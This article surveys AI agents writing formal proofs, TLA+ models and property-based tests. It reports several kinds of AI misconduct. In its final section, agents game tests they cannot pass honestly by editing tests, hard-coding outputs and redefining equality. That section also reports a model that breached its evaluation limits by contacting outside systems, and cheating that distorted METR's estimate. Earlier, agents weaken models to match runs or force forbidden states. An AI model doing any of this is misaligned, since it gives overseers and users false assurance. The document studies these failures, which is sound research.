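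On an older benchmark, where models only had to add missing proof hints to existing Dafny programs, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 96% counts a task as solved if any of several models solved it. The best single model solved about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Most tasks in these benchmarks involve a single function, so the percentages may not hold for a 40,000-line program. The models tested are also at least a year old now.

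More recent examples suggest that AI can now write much larger proofs. Anthropic has announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of Lean. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and using AI to complete the proofs. Cedar's team thought this kind of direct proof was impractical two years earlier, but cryptographic code has unusually clear specifications.

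clawdbytes' *When AI writes the software who verifies it* (2026) summarises an essay that appears to be by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The essay points out that a general-purpose AI proved a version of zlib correct without any special training. It argues that the limits on verified software no longer come from AI's ability but from the proof platform: how useful its feedback is, how much it automates, and how many existing results a proof can build on.

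This is a strong argument about the work of writing proofs, which took most of the effort on seL4. But the models in the 2025 benchmark started with a formal specification, so their success rates don't measure how well they can decide what a program should do. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state and millions to prove, but for the storage service, stating everything it should do might be the harder part.

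An early version of Cedar could report the length of a string, but comparison tests showed that the model and the Rust code could return different lengths for the same string. A computer can store the letter "é" as an "e" followed by a separate accent, which is one character to a reader, two code points in Unicode and three bytes in UTF-8. An AI could have proved the code correct for any of these definitions of length, but somebody had to choose one. The team removed the feature because they decided it confused users more than it helped them.

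People can also disagree about what a specification should include. When Fonseca and colleagues reported that IronFleet's specification allowed repeated requests, its developers replied that they already knew, and that preventing repetition was not part of the guarantee as they understood it. They added a comment to the code saying so. A more capable prover would not have settled whether users needed the system to prevent repetition.

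Cheaper proofs should still change what companies ask for. Some properties, such as never crashing or recovering the original data after compression, require few decisions. A company could ask an agent to prove these for all 40,000 lines, not just the most critical parts. It could even ask for a proof that the storage service always matches the thirty-line dictionary. But someone would still have to decide how the dictionary handles simultaneous writes and find out whether the disk behaves as the proof assumes.

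## Formal models written by AI agents

AI agents could take over much of the work that has kept design models rare, even if they can't decide what a storage service should do. AWS engineers needed two to three weeks to learn TLA+ and get useful results, and the CCF team spent about two engineer-months getting recorded runs to match its model. If an agent could do this work in an afternoon, a company could model every design it considers important.

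An agent might write a model from a prose description, before any code exists, or from finished code. A description conveys what the designers want but leaves gaps, while code specifies every detail but may include mistakes. Published results are much better for models written from code, partly because researchers have given agents better tools for that task.

### Models from a prose description

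*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on 26 specifications from a public collection. In the two most successful prompt styles, a model saw three worked examples and the comments from a specification, and had to write the TLA+. A parser checked the syntax. TLC then checked the specifications that parsed, using the original's configuration file, which sets the size of the TLA+ model and names the properties to check. Twenty-five of the language models were open-weight, so anyone can download them, and included versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. Under every prompt style, these 25 produced valid syntax no more than 26.6% of the time on average and passed TLC no more than 8.6% of the time.

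The 8.6% is a poor guide to what AI can do. One small DeepSeek model succeeded on 14 of the 26 specifications under one prompt style. No open-weight model succeeded under the other three styles, but at least some of those failures came from faults in the test set-up, such as clashing directories. The five proprietary models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were tested with only one of those three styles, so the study is weak evidence of what the strongest models of its time could do.

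*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari et al., 2026) gives better evidence about stronger models. It used 100 specifications, leaving out trivial ones with a single reachable state, and gave each model one attempt per description. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote valid syntax for 87% and passed TLC on 16%. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 10%. GPT-5 passed on 4%, although 89% of its outputs had valid syntax. None of three open-weight models passed on more than 1%. The three stronger models together passed on 25% of the basic specifications and 2% of the harder ones.

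Most of their failures came from mismatched names. For example, given a description of a 12-hour clock, one model wrote valid TLA+ that TLC couldn't run, because it called the overall formula "Spec" when the configuration file expected "HC" and added a constant that the file didn't define. When Bisharat and colleagues supplied the names, Opus 4.5's score rose from 16% to 26%. These scores probably understate how useful an agent would be in ordinary use, where it would write its own configuration file and could run TLC and fix the errors.

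The language models tested in the two prose studies are also out of date. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were all released in 2025. Neither study includes Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, which researchers have since tried on writing formal models from code.

Training helps, at least on simple problems. Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (*TLA-Prover*, 2026) started with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,053 checked examples, then on repairing its own broken specifications, rewarding each repair that got further through the checks. The trained model passed nine of 30 new problems, up from none before training. They compare this 30% pass rate with the 8.6% average, but that average comes from other models on other problems.

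The trained model's nine successes include six of the nine problems about mutual exclusion, scheduling and workflows, but none of the 12 about communication, concurrency, transactions and puzzles. It solved no more when it was shown TLC's error messages and allowed to try again, because it kept repeating the same wrong structure.

### Passes that show nothing

An agent that writes both the model and its invariants can get a vacuous pass without noticing, for example because nothing ever happens in the model.

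Bisharat and colleagues rechecked the 30 passes by the three stronger AI models, counting a pass only if the formal model reached more than one state and checked a property of its behaviour. Nine of the 30 formal models never left their initial state. Another nine checked only a type invariant, which says that each variable holds the right kind of value, for example that the hour is a number from 1 to 12. Counting only the other 12 reduces the overall pass rate from 10% to 4%.

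They also report a stricter figure of 1.7%, from a test that replaces each invariant with "true" and expects the run to fail. This figure is hard to interpret, because a model that passes with its real invariant should also pass with "true", which every state satisfies. The run may fail if the model also uses the invariant's formula for a second purpose. In the clock, for example, the formula also sets the starting hour, so replacing it leaves TLC without a proper starting state.

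*TLA-Prover* uses a more sensible test, which changes the invariant slightly and requires TLC to find a violation. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and cycles through 0, 1 and 2, and the invariant is that it always stays between 0 and 2. If the test changes this to "between 1 and 2", the starting value of 0 violates it, so the original invariant was at least excluding something. TLC found a violation for all nine of the trained model's passes.

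But most of them rely on type invariants, which *TLA+-Bench* would not count. For the storage service, the type invariant "every stored value is a string of bytes" would pass the same test, because TLC would report a violation if it were changed to "every stored value is a number". However, a service that lost every write would still satisfy the original invariant.

Breaking the model while leaving the invariant alone is more informative. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) took a correct model of a lock that only one thread can hold at a time and changed it so that releasing the lock did nothing. All three invariants still held, including the one against two threads holding the lock at once, because the first thread to take the lock kept it forever.

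### Models from existing code

*SysMoBench* (2025) was the first benchmark to test whether AI can model real systems from their source code. It covers eleven systems, from a lock in an operating system to Etcd, a database that uses Raft to keep its copies consistent. Each model goes through four phases:

1. **Syntax.** A parser checks that the model is valid TLA+.
2. **Execution.** TLC explores the model and must not hit an error.
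3. **Conformance.** The benchmark takes steps recorded from the real system, puts the model in the state before each one, and checks that it ends in the state the system reached.
4. **Invariants.** TLC checks properties that experts wrote for that system.

Dubray summarises the published results. Leading models scored close to 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants.

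A 2026 article by the benchmark's developers for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers, describes a typical failure. Asked to model Etcd's version of Raft, Claude wrote a specification that had valid syntax, ran in TLC and looked polished, but closely resembled the one in the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd. Such a model can't reveal the faults that matter most, because the published algorithm is already well studied. CCF's vote-counting bug, for example, was in a rule that CCF's developers had changed.

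This failure may be less common in ordinary business software, which has no textbook version to copy. *SysMoBench* (2026), a review of the benchmark of the same name, points out that five of the benchmark's seven distributed systems solve variations of the same problem, which is getting machines to agree on a leader or a log.

Newer models still struggle with large systems. Dubray gave four Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, some of the benchmark's tasks and let them write in JavaScript instead of TLA+. With a suitably simple format, all 40 attempts at two small systems passed every phase, but none of the 20 attempts at Etcd did. Most errors were in the rule for when a machine should vote for a new leader, and the models again tended to write the textbook version.

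Fable 5 came closest. Four of its five attempts matched all 97 recorded steps but then violated an invariant. Fable had left out a safeguard, present in the real code, against a leader claiming that more of the log is committed than a follower holds. It reasoned that a correct leader never does this, which is true, but the checker also tried messages that no correct leader would send.

After being told which steps and invariants had failed, the AI models fixed six of the 20 attempts. Sonnet 4.6 fixed the failures it was shown but sometimes broke much more, and one of its attempts went from 95 matching steps to 59. Anyone who lets an agent repair a formal model therefore has to repeat all the checks.

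Conformance scores can also depend on who or what matches the model to the recorded steps. Haiku 4.5 wrote a TLA+ model of the lock in which "acquire" meant only requesting the lock. An agent that did the matching adopted this meaning and gave the model a perfect score. A fixed comparison in which "acquire" means getting the lock could have produced a very different score.

### How Specula works

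Much of the team behind *SysMoBench* went on to build Specula, a system that has coding agents write TLA+ models and use them to find bugs. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, ran it mainly with Opus 4.8. Nobody has to write a model or an invariant. The agents work through five steps:

1. **Infer invariants.** They read the code, comments, tests, bug reports and past changes, and must cite evidence for each invariant they propose.
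2. **Build a model.** They include whatever could affect an invariant and leave out the rest. For a hash table, they modelled the slots that hold entries but not the function that picks a slot. They then make smaller versions for particular scenarios, for example by switching off crashes.
3. **Validate traces.** They add logging to the code, run it, and correct the model or the logging until the model allows every recorded run.
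4. **Check.** TLC searches each scenario for a state that violates an invariant.
5. **Reproduce.** They write a test that tries to make the real code follow TLC's trace, mostly by adding delays to control the order of events. They may not call private functions or put the system directly into a bad state.

If a step fails, the agents have to work out which earlier step went wrong and return to it.

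The third step is risky on its own, because an agent can make a recorded run match by changing the model to allow more behaviors. In the database Kudu, followers copy log entries from a leader. To match one run, an agent changed the model so that a follower always replaced the end of its log with whatever arrived. The run then matched, but a delayed message could now erase a committed entry. TLC caught this error because it also checked the invariant that two machines never commit different entries at the same position. The follower should have replaced only entries that conflict with the leader's.

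The first step has to allow for systems that deliberately depart from the textbook. In Raft, a committed entry must already be on the disks of a majority of machines. Specula used this rule for Etcd, but found that it was wrong for MongoDB, which can be set to report an entry as committed once a majority holds it in memory. This makes writes faster, but checking it against the textbook rule would have raised a false alarm. The agents found the change that introduced this behaviour and used a weaker invariant, that a server never reports an entry as committed before the entry is in its own log.

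But a customer who expects every confirmed write to survive a power cut could still lose data with this setting, even though the weaker invariant would hold. The agents learned what MongoDB's developers had decided, which may differ from what a particular customer needs.

### What Specula found

Cheng and colleagues used Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. They had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. TLC found 200 of the 249, and the agents noticed the others while reading and modelling the code.

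One of the bugs had been present for at least five years in libgomp, the part of the GCC compiler that lets programs divide work among threads. Threads that finish early sleep at a barrier until the others catch up. If events happen in a rare order, the program wakes a sleeping thread without recording that work is waiting, so the thread goes back to sleep and the program hangs. Specula added a delay at one point in the code, which made the hang happen every time. A libgomp developer confirmed the bug.

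Without the reproduction step, developers would have received roughly one false report for every real one, because the agents make many mistakes. The agents had to repair the model for all 48 systems and revise invariants for 36 of them. Of the violations that reached the reproduction step, slightly under half were real bugs, and about the same share came from errors in the agents' models or invariants.

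A reproduced violation is strong evidence of a bug, because it shows that the code can reach a state the invariant forbids. The developers still have to agree that the state is wrong. They had confirmed 76% of the reported bugs, but four of the 48 projects, one of them a research prototype, accounted for 46 of the 68 confirmations. None of the 15 bugs listed for MongoDB had been confirmed.

A run on one system took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours and cost between $19 and $168, with a median of $57. People still have to review the results, which took an hour and a half for libgomp. That is far less than CCF's team needed, so AI seems to remove most of the work of writing a model of existing code and matching it to the code.

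Cheng and colleagues also compared Specula with plain coding agents and with weaker models on five of the systems, and scored the TLA+ models with *SysMoBench*'s measures.

| Method | AI model | Conformance | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | Opus 4.8 | 70% | 2 |
| Coding agent with standard TLA+ tools | Opus 4.8 | 75% | 3 |
| Specula | Opus 4.8 | 100% | 62 |
| Specula | Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 10 |
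| Specula | Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 0 |

The same AI model found about 20 times as many bugs with Specula's process as with standard TLA+ tools. The process clearly helps, but some of the difference may come from extra effort, since Specula cost between five and 37 times as much as the coding agent alone. The whole process was also replaced at once, so the comparison doesn't show which step contributes most.

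Sonnet's TLA+ models scored 90% on conformance, yet Specula found only a sixth as many bugs with them. A model can score well by reproducing the ordinary behaviour that recorded runs mostly show, while leaving out the details on which a rare bug depends. Sonnet also broke the rules of the reproduction step six times by forcing the running system into a forbidden state and treating the result as a bug.

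### When Specula finds nothing

In their evaluation of Specula, Cheng and colleagues don't estimate how many bugs it misses. Specula found 42 already known bugs, but they don't say how many other known bugs it could have found. They acknowledge that the agents may leave out a property or model something wrongly, so a bug can go undetected.

In the comparison with weaker models, Specula running on Sonnet 4.6 found no bugs in MongoDB or in sofa-jraft, a Java version of Raft. The full results list 15 bugs in MongoDB and ten in sofa-jraft, so anyone who ran only the Sonnet version might have wrongly concluded that both systems were sound. Even with Opus 4.8, Specula found 62 bugs in five systems during the comparison, while the full results list 82 for the same systems. The two counts may cover different parts of the code.

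Errors in an invariant are especially hard to notice when they make it too weak. If an invariant is too strict, TLC reports a violation, and the agents investigate and find that the code is behaving properly. This happened with SONiC, an operating system for network switches. The agents assumed that the two gateways of a link are never both on standby. TLC found that both can legitimately be on standby, for example while one hands over to the other, and the agents needed four revisions to get the invariant right. An invariant that is too weak, or that the agents never thought of, produces no violation, so they have nothing to investigate.

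Specula's agents also wrote few liveness properties, only 0.9% of their invariants. They mostly relied on TLC's check for deadlock, a state from which no step is possible. That check catches a system that has stopped, but it can miss one that keeps running and never answers a request.

The agents cited bug reports and code reviews for 74% of their invariants, and past fixes or tests for 43%. The company with the 40,000 unread lines would have hardly any such history, because an agent wrote its service in four days, and the same agent wrote whatever comments and tests exist. If that agent misunderstood what "confirmed" means, its code and comments may contain the same mistake, and a second agent could easily infer an invariant that treats the mistake as intended behavior.

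The company can avoid this problem by writing the most important invariants itself and leaving the modelling, logging and checking to agents. "No confirmed write is ever lost" is short enough for a person to write and review. The company would also have to say which failures the service must survive, and whether these include every machine losing power at once. MongoDB's faster setting can lose a confirmed write in that case.

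## Property tests written by AI agents

A property that an agent infers from code can repeat the code's mistakes. Suppose a company asks an agent to build a billing system for its storage service. Under the requirements, customers who store at least 1,000 GB get 10% off storage charges but pay full price for data transfer. The agent misreads this and takes 10% off the whole bill. It makes the same mistake in the code that charges customers, the code that prints invoices, and the comments in both. A qualifying customer with $100 of storage charges and $20 of transfer charges should pay $110 but pays $108.

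Another agent then writes property-based tests for this code. It might choose any of these properties:

| Property | Where an agent could find it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice shows the amount charged | Code | Pass |
| Large customers pay 90% of their storage and transfer charges | Code | Pass |
| The discount never increases a bill | Code or requirements | Pass |
| An extra $1 of transfer adds $1 to the bill | Requirements | Fail |

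The three properties that pass would still pass on ten million random bills. An agent that reads only the code has little reason to write the property that fails, because there is no sign in the code that the discount should exclude transfer.

### Properties from the code

Later work on agents that write property tests builds on a method from 2025. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.1 a prompt with six steps:

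1. Work out whether the target is a function, a file or a larger module.
2. Read its code and documentation.
3. Propose properties that this evidence strongly supports.
4. Write the tests.
5. Run them, decide whether each failure is a real bug or a faulty test, and check that each pass means something.
6. Report the real bugs, with a short program that reproduces each one.

The agent tested 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues had Opus 4.1 score the reports, then drew 50 at random from the top 80%. Two of them reviewed these by hand and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid and worth reporting. Both percentages may be lower for all 984 reports, since the sample left out the lowest-scoring ones. Of the 21 reports selected by a stricter scoring scheme, 18 were valid. Developers accepted fixes for three of the bugs, including one in NumPy,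 a widely used numerical library, where a function sometimes returned negative numbers when it never should.

The prompt limited the agent to testing properties stated in the code's documentation or comments, or evident from how other code uses it. This rule makes sense for a library like NumPy, whose documentation records what its developers have long intended. But the agent couldn't always tell a bug from a deliberate choice. It reported that a function in another library sometimes put Easter on a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports different calendars. The billing system's documentation is a weaker guide to what was intended, because all of it comes from the agent that misread the discount.

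### What the test writer needs to know

Requirements can supply information that the code lacks. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much this helps. Two Claude models wrote 48 short Python functions from brief descriptions, 30 of which had bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models, then wrote tests for all 48 functions without seeing the code.

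| What the test writer received | Buggy functions caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The description | 0 |
| The description, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The description, and an instruction to list the expected behaviours first | 2 |
| The description, and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 |
| The description, and an instruction to write property-based tests | 28 |
| The full rules, as a paragraph | 27 |
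| The full rules, as a list with one test for each | 30 |

Property-based tests did almost as well as the full list of rules. But two of the 15 sets also rejected a correct program, because the model had invented a rule that the Roman numeral IIII is an error. When Haeri and Ghelichi deleted the list's rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 buggy functions.

The comparison favours the full rules, because Haeri and Ghelichi wrote the descriptions to leave out edge cases that the rules cover. A test writer given only a description has to guess the rules for those cases. The study still shows that writing more tests is a poor substitute for knowing the rules.

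Giving an agent both the requirements and the code doesn't fully solve the problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave language models, including GPT-5.5, each program and its requirements and asked for a formal specification, without saying whether the program was correct. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but some passed because the model's specification was too weak to exclude the bug or described the wrong behaviour as correct. This still happened when the models had to work out the expected behaviour from the requirements before using the code.

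### Writing the invariants before opening the code

Shukla and colleagues use the same order in Spec-Driven PBT, their method for testing whole applications. The agent may not open the code until it has written a first list of plain-language invariants from the requirements. It then reads the code to find inputs and sequences of actions that might violate those invariants. It can add or change invariants at this stage, but it is told not to treat the code as the standard for correct behavior.

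They tried the method on 25 applications from ViBench, a collection of software that coding agents built from product requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 had built 15 of them and Claude Opus 5 the other ten. For comparison, they adapted the method of Maaz and colleagues and gave it only the code. Opus 5 did the testing with both methods.

The specification-driven agent wrote 566 tests and the code-driven agent wrote 1,384. Together they found 169 candidate bugs. Both methods found 70 of these, the specification-driven method alone found 56, and the code-driven method alone found 43. The two methods tended to find different kinds of bug:

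| Kind of bug | Example | Only specification-driven | Only code-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | An empty quantity adds one item to a shopping cart | 9 | 21 |
| Logic and calculation | A total doesn't follow the product's own formula | 15 | 8 |
| State and lifecycle | A request to follow a private account stays pending after the account becomes public | 19 | 5 |
| Simultaneous actions | One of two commits made at the same time disappears | 7 | 4 |
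| Access and identity | A new user can't log in with the name they registered | 6 | 5 |

The disappearing commit is much like the lost update in the counter program. The application resembles GitHub, where programmers save changes to shared code as commits. One of its requirements is that nobody can remove a commit from the history. The agent derived the invariant that every commit the application accepts must appear in the history, and tested it with two to five people committing at once. Even with two, the application confirmed both commits but kept only one. The code-driven agent also tested simultaneous actions, but only where the code documented some guarantee about them. The function that saves commits had no such documentation, so the agent did not test simultaneous commits.

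An agent could find the login bug only by reading the code. The application checked each username exactly as the user typed it but stored a standardised form, so some names with unusual characters changed between the two steps. A requirements document is unlikely to mention this, so the agent would have to notice that two parts of the code treat the same name differently.

Sometimes both methods find a bug, but only the requirements show how to fix it. In a chat application like Discord, one part of the code decides whether to show a button for removing a member, and another carries out the removal. The two parts disagreed about whether a member could remove another of the same rank. The requirements allow this, so the button code was wrong. The code-driven agent proposed changing the removal code instead, which would have made its test pass but left both parts violating the requirements.

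### How far to trust the comparison

Another Opus 5 agent decided which failing tests revealed bugs and which had the same cause. It didn't know which method had produced each test, but models can be poor judges of whether a failure reveals a bug. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) found that models frequently misjudged correct code as failing its requirements. Shukla and colleagues checked 25 of the candidate bugs by hand and judged all 25 genuine, though they weren't sure that four mattered in practice. If those 25 are representative, the 3/*N* rule for passing tests suggests that at most about 12% of all candidates are false.

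The specification-driven method found 126 bugs in total and the code-driven method found 113, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The specification-driven method found more bugs in 14 applications and fewer in six.

Its efficiency is also hard to interpret, because the two agents had different prompts as well as different sources. Shukla and colleagues ran a second comparison with closely matched prompts, in which one agent wrote its invariants only from the requirements and the other only from the code. Neither could change the meaning of its invariants afterwards. The agent with the requirements wrote more tests (704 versus 502) but found fewer bugs (78 versus 117), so starting from the requirements doesn't explain why the main method needed so few tests. The result also supports letting the agent add invariants after it reads the code.

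The evidence is stronger that the two sources lead to different bugs. In the matched comparison, the agents shared only 37 of 158 candidates. When Shukla and colleagues ran the original methods three times each, mistakes in handling input made up 26% to 27% of the specification-driven method's bugs and 42% to 48% of the code-driven method's. Some of the difference in individual bugs is still probably luck, since the six runs together found 270 distinct candidates, more than twice as many as any single run.

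### Libraries with known bugs

Nobody knows how many bugs the 25 applications contain, so the comparison can't show how many both methods missed. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries to build *PBT-Bench*. Each bug breaks a documented rule but passes the library's existing tests, and ordinary random inputs rarely trigger it.

Shukla and colleagues report that their specification-driven agent found 88% of these bugs and their code-driven agent 85%. Both agents found 288 of the same bugs, far more overlap than in the applications. But both received the documentation this time, so the result is little evidence about the value of independent requirements. The documentation also describes what individual functions do, whereas the requirements for the applications describe what users do. The 88% figure can't be used to estimate the share of bugs that such tests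 would catch in ordinary software, because Jing and colleagues included only bugs that a property-based test can expose.

The wording of a request can greatly affect how many bugs an agent finds. When Jing and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a test that fails because of a bug, it usually stopped after exposing one and found 39% of the bugs overall. When they told it to write property-based tests for the documented rules, it found 81%.

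They also examined a sample of the bugs that agents missed while writing property-based tests. In 31% of these cases, the agent had set the generator to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug. In another 31%, the generator's range of values was too narrow. An agent testing the storage service could make the same mistake by discarding sequences that store a key again after deleting it, perhaps because they seem unrealistic. It would then never find the clean-up bug, even with a perfect property.

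### Using properties to guide repairs

A failing property can also help an agent correct its own code. In *PGS*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model write a program while another derived properties from the task description and looked for inputs that made the program violate them. When a property failed, the first model received the property and the shortest input that violated it, and had up to five attempts to repair the program. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 63.1% to 75.5%. The best other repair method they tried with that model reached 72.8%.

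He and colleagues wanted to avoid a "cycle of self-deception", in which a model's tests contain the same errors as its code. They argue that properties help because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. On 100 problems, a DeepSeek model was right 87% of the time when checking and 63% when writing the program. Using a different model to write the properties gave slightly worse results than using the same one for both jobs, but the substitutes were weaker models, so separate models could still have an advantage. A model can evidently catch some of its own mistakes if it works from the task description.

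In one analysis, 25.3% of the programs gave wrong answers before any repair, and the property checks caught only about half of these.

The method also depends on a few examples with known answers, which it uses to discard false properties. For the billing system, including one correct bill in the requirements, with $100 for storage, $20 for transfer and a total of $110, would rule out the property that large customers pay 90% of all charges.

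Without such help, a wrong test can make the code worse. In 2026, Haeri and Ghelichi also used their tests to guide repairs. The tests written from the description and an instruction to cover edge cases caught 18 buggy functions, but the repairs fully fixed only 11 of them. With the full list of rules, the repairs fixed all 30. In another task, a function had to write one hour as "1h". A test written without this rule expected "1h 0m 0s", and the repairs moved the code towards that wrong answer.

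### Reviewing a list instead of the code

Shukla and colleagues suggest that people could review the list of invariants without reading the code or the tests. Their specification-driven agent wrote about 23 tests per application, so the lists may be short enough for this to be practical. However, their experiments measure how many bugs the agents find, not how well people review the lists. For now, it seems reasonable to expect a list to help people notice wrong or missing invariants, but not weak tests.

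Even a list of properties taken from the code could help someone who knows what the company wants. The property "large customers pay 90% of their storage and transfer charges" passes every test of the billing system, but whoever set the discount would probably see the mistake as soon as they read it.

The closest evidence comes from *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a tool that translates Python code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, then highlights lines that may not match the user's request and asks about them. It first examines 394 bugs in code written by Claude Opus 4.7 and a DeepSeek model. Two experienced programmers judged that 325 of them (82%) were visible in the English version. For most of these, a reader would need only the faulty line and a few around it to see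 the bug.

That 82% is closer to an upper limit than to the share a typical reader would catch, since the programmers also had the failing tests and error messages. In a separate evaluation, the complete tool raised the share of correct programs from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the test. The tool also checks the code automatically, so the improvement doesn't come from reading alone. The tool's English version describes the whole program, so it is much longer than a list of 20 or 30 invariants.

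Between 44% and 47% of the visible bugs arose because the request left something unspecified and the model made a plausible choice that the user didn't want. A list of invariants drawn only from the requirements would probably omit these choices too. The company therefore has reason to ask for two lists, one of what the requirements specify and one of what the code does in cases they don't cover. It should also keep the first version of the requirements list, because Shukla and colleagues let their agent remove or reword invariants after it reads the code.

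People may still disagree about whether a broken property matters. The two reviewers in the study by Maaz and colleagues agreed only somewhat more often than chance before they discussed their judgements. But they were assessing other people's libraries, and the company should find it easier to say what its own discount means.

A list of invariants can also make a test sound stronger than it is. "Every accepted commit appears in the history" would accurately describe a test in which only one person commits at a time, and that test would have passed. The agent should therefore state next to each invariant which situations the test generated, such as "two to five people commit at once". A reviewer can then ask about missing situations without reading any code.

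## What changes when an agent works to pass the check

The engineers who tested ShardStore wanted it to keep customers' data, so when a useless version could have passed their crash tests, they added a test to exclude it. A coding agent may in effect be working to pass the tests instead, because developers often train agents by rewarding them when tests pass, and users tell agents to keep going until they do. Both practices favour anything that makes the tests pass, including things the user would reject. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

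Suppose the tests for the storage service send it random commands and compare its replies with the dictionary's. The agent's disk code keeps producing wrong replies. The agent could repair that code, or it could keep everything in memory and write nothing to disk. The second version would pass every test but lose every value in the first power cut. The tests would miss this new fault because they check only the replies and never restart the machine.

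Most evidence about how well checks work concerns accidental faults. Mutation testing, for example, measures how many planted faults the tests catch, but nobody picks those faults for their ability to pass the tests. A high score is therefore weak evidence about the faults that remain after an agent has tried many versions and kept one that passed.

### How searching weakens a pass

Suppose an agent delivers 100 results, of which 60 are correct, and all 60 pass the check. If 10% of the 40 faulty results also pass, there are 64 passes, and 94% of them are correct. Now suppose the agent reworks its faulty results, without correcting them, until 80% of them pass. There are then 92 passes, and 65% of them are correct. The company would see the pass rate rise from 64% to 92% and might conclude that the agent had improved, although it had completed no more tasks correctly.

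This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose 40 of the 100 tasks are beyond the agent, and each faulty attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing. If the agent may try each task up to 15 times, it will eventually pass 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, of the tasks it can't do, and all of those passes will be faulty. Retrying would be harmless if every attempt at every task had the same 60% chance of being correct, because 94% of the passes would still be correct.

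### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what agents do when no correct program can pass the tests. They took programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real open-source Python project. They had an AI model alter the tests to contradict the task's description, either by making a single expected value wrong or by having two tests require different results for the same input. They told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated.

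GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks where one value in the tests was wrong and 54% of those where two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests, some wrote code that recognised the tested input and returned the value needed to pass, and some changed what it means for two values to be equal.

These models are from 2025. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports 81% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't describe the experiment, so the figure is weak evidence that the problem has grown.

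These figures show what agents do on tasks where honest work fails. They don't mean that most of an agent's passes on ordinary tasks are dishonest, but an agent given a task beyond its ability is also in a position where honest work fails.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour when it tested models' hacking skills. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string in a simulated computer system while staying within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to break these limits. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which suggests that training methods matter as well as ability. In one task, which was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but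 did no damage.

Cheating can also make it impossible to say how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

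| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success overestimates the model if it couldn't. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

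### Patches that pass but are wrong

An agent can also pass a weak check without breaking any rule. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches (proposed code changes) from three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They also had a language model write tests to reveal differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't always a mistake, though. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged only 28.6% certainly wrong. From this, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are incorrect.

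One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic simplification turned off, SymPy raised an error when creating ordinary points because it misidentified their coordinates as imaginary. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the tool's patch skipped that check whenever simplification was off. The patch removed the reported error and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also made SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates.

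If 11% of passing patches are wrong, 89% are right, which is closer to the 94% in the example than to the 65%. But the tools in this study are old, and the estimate counts only patches that were certainly wrong.

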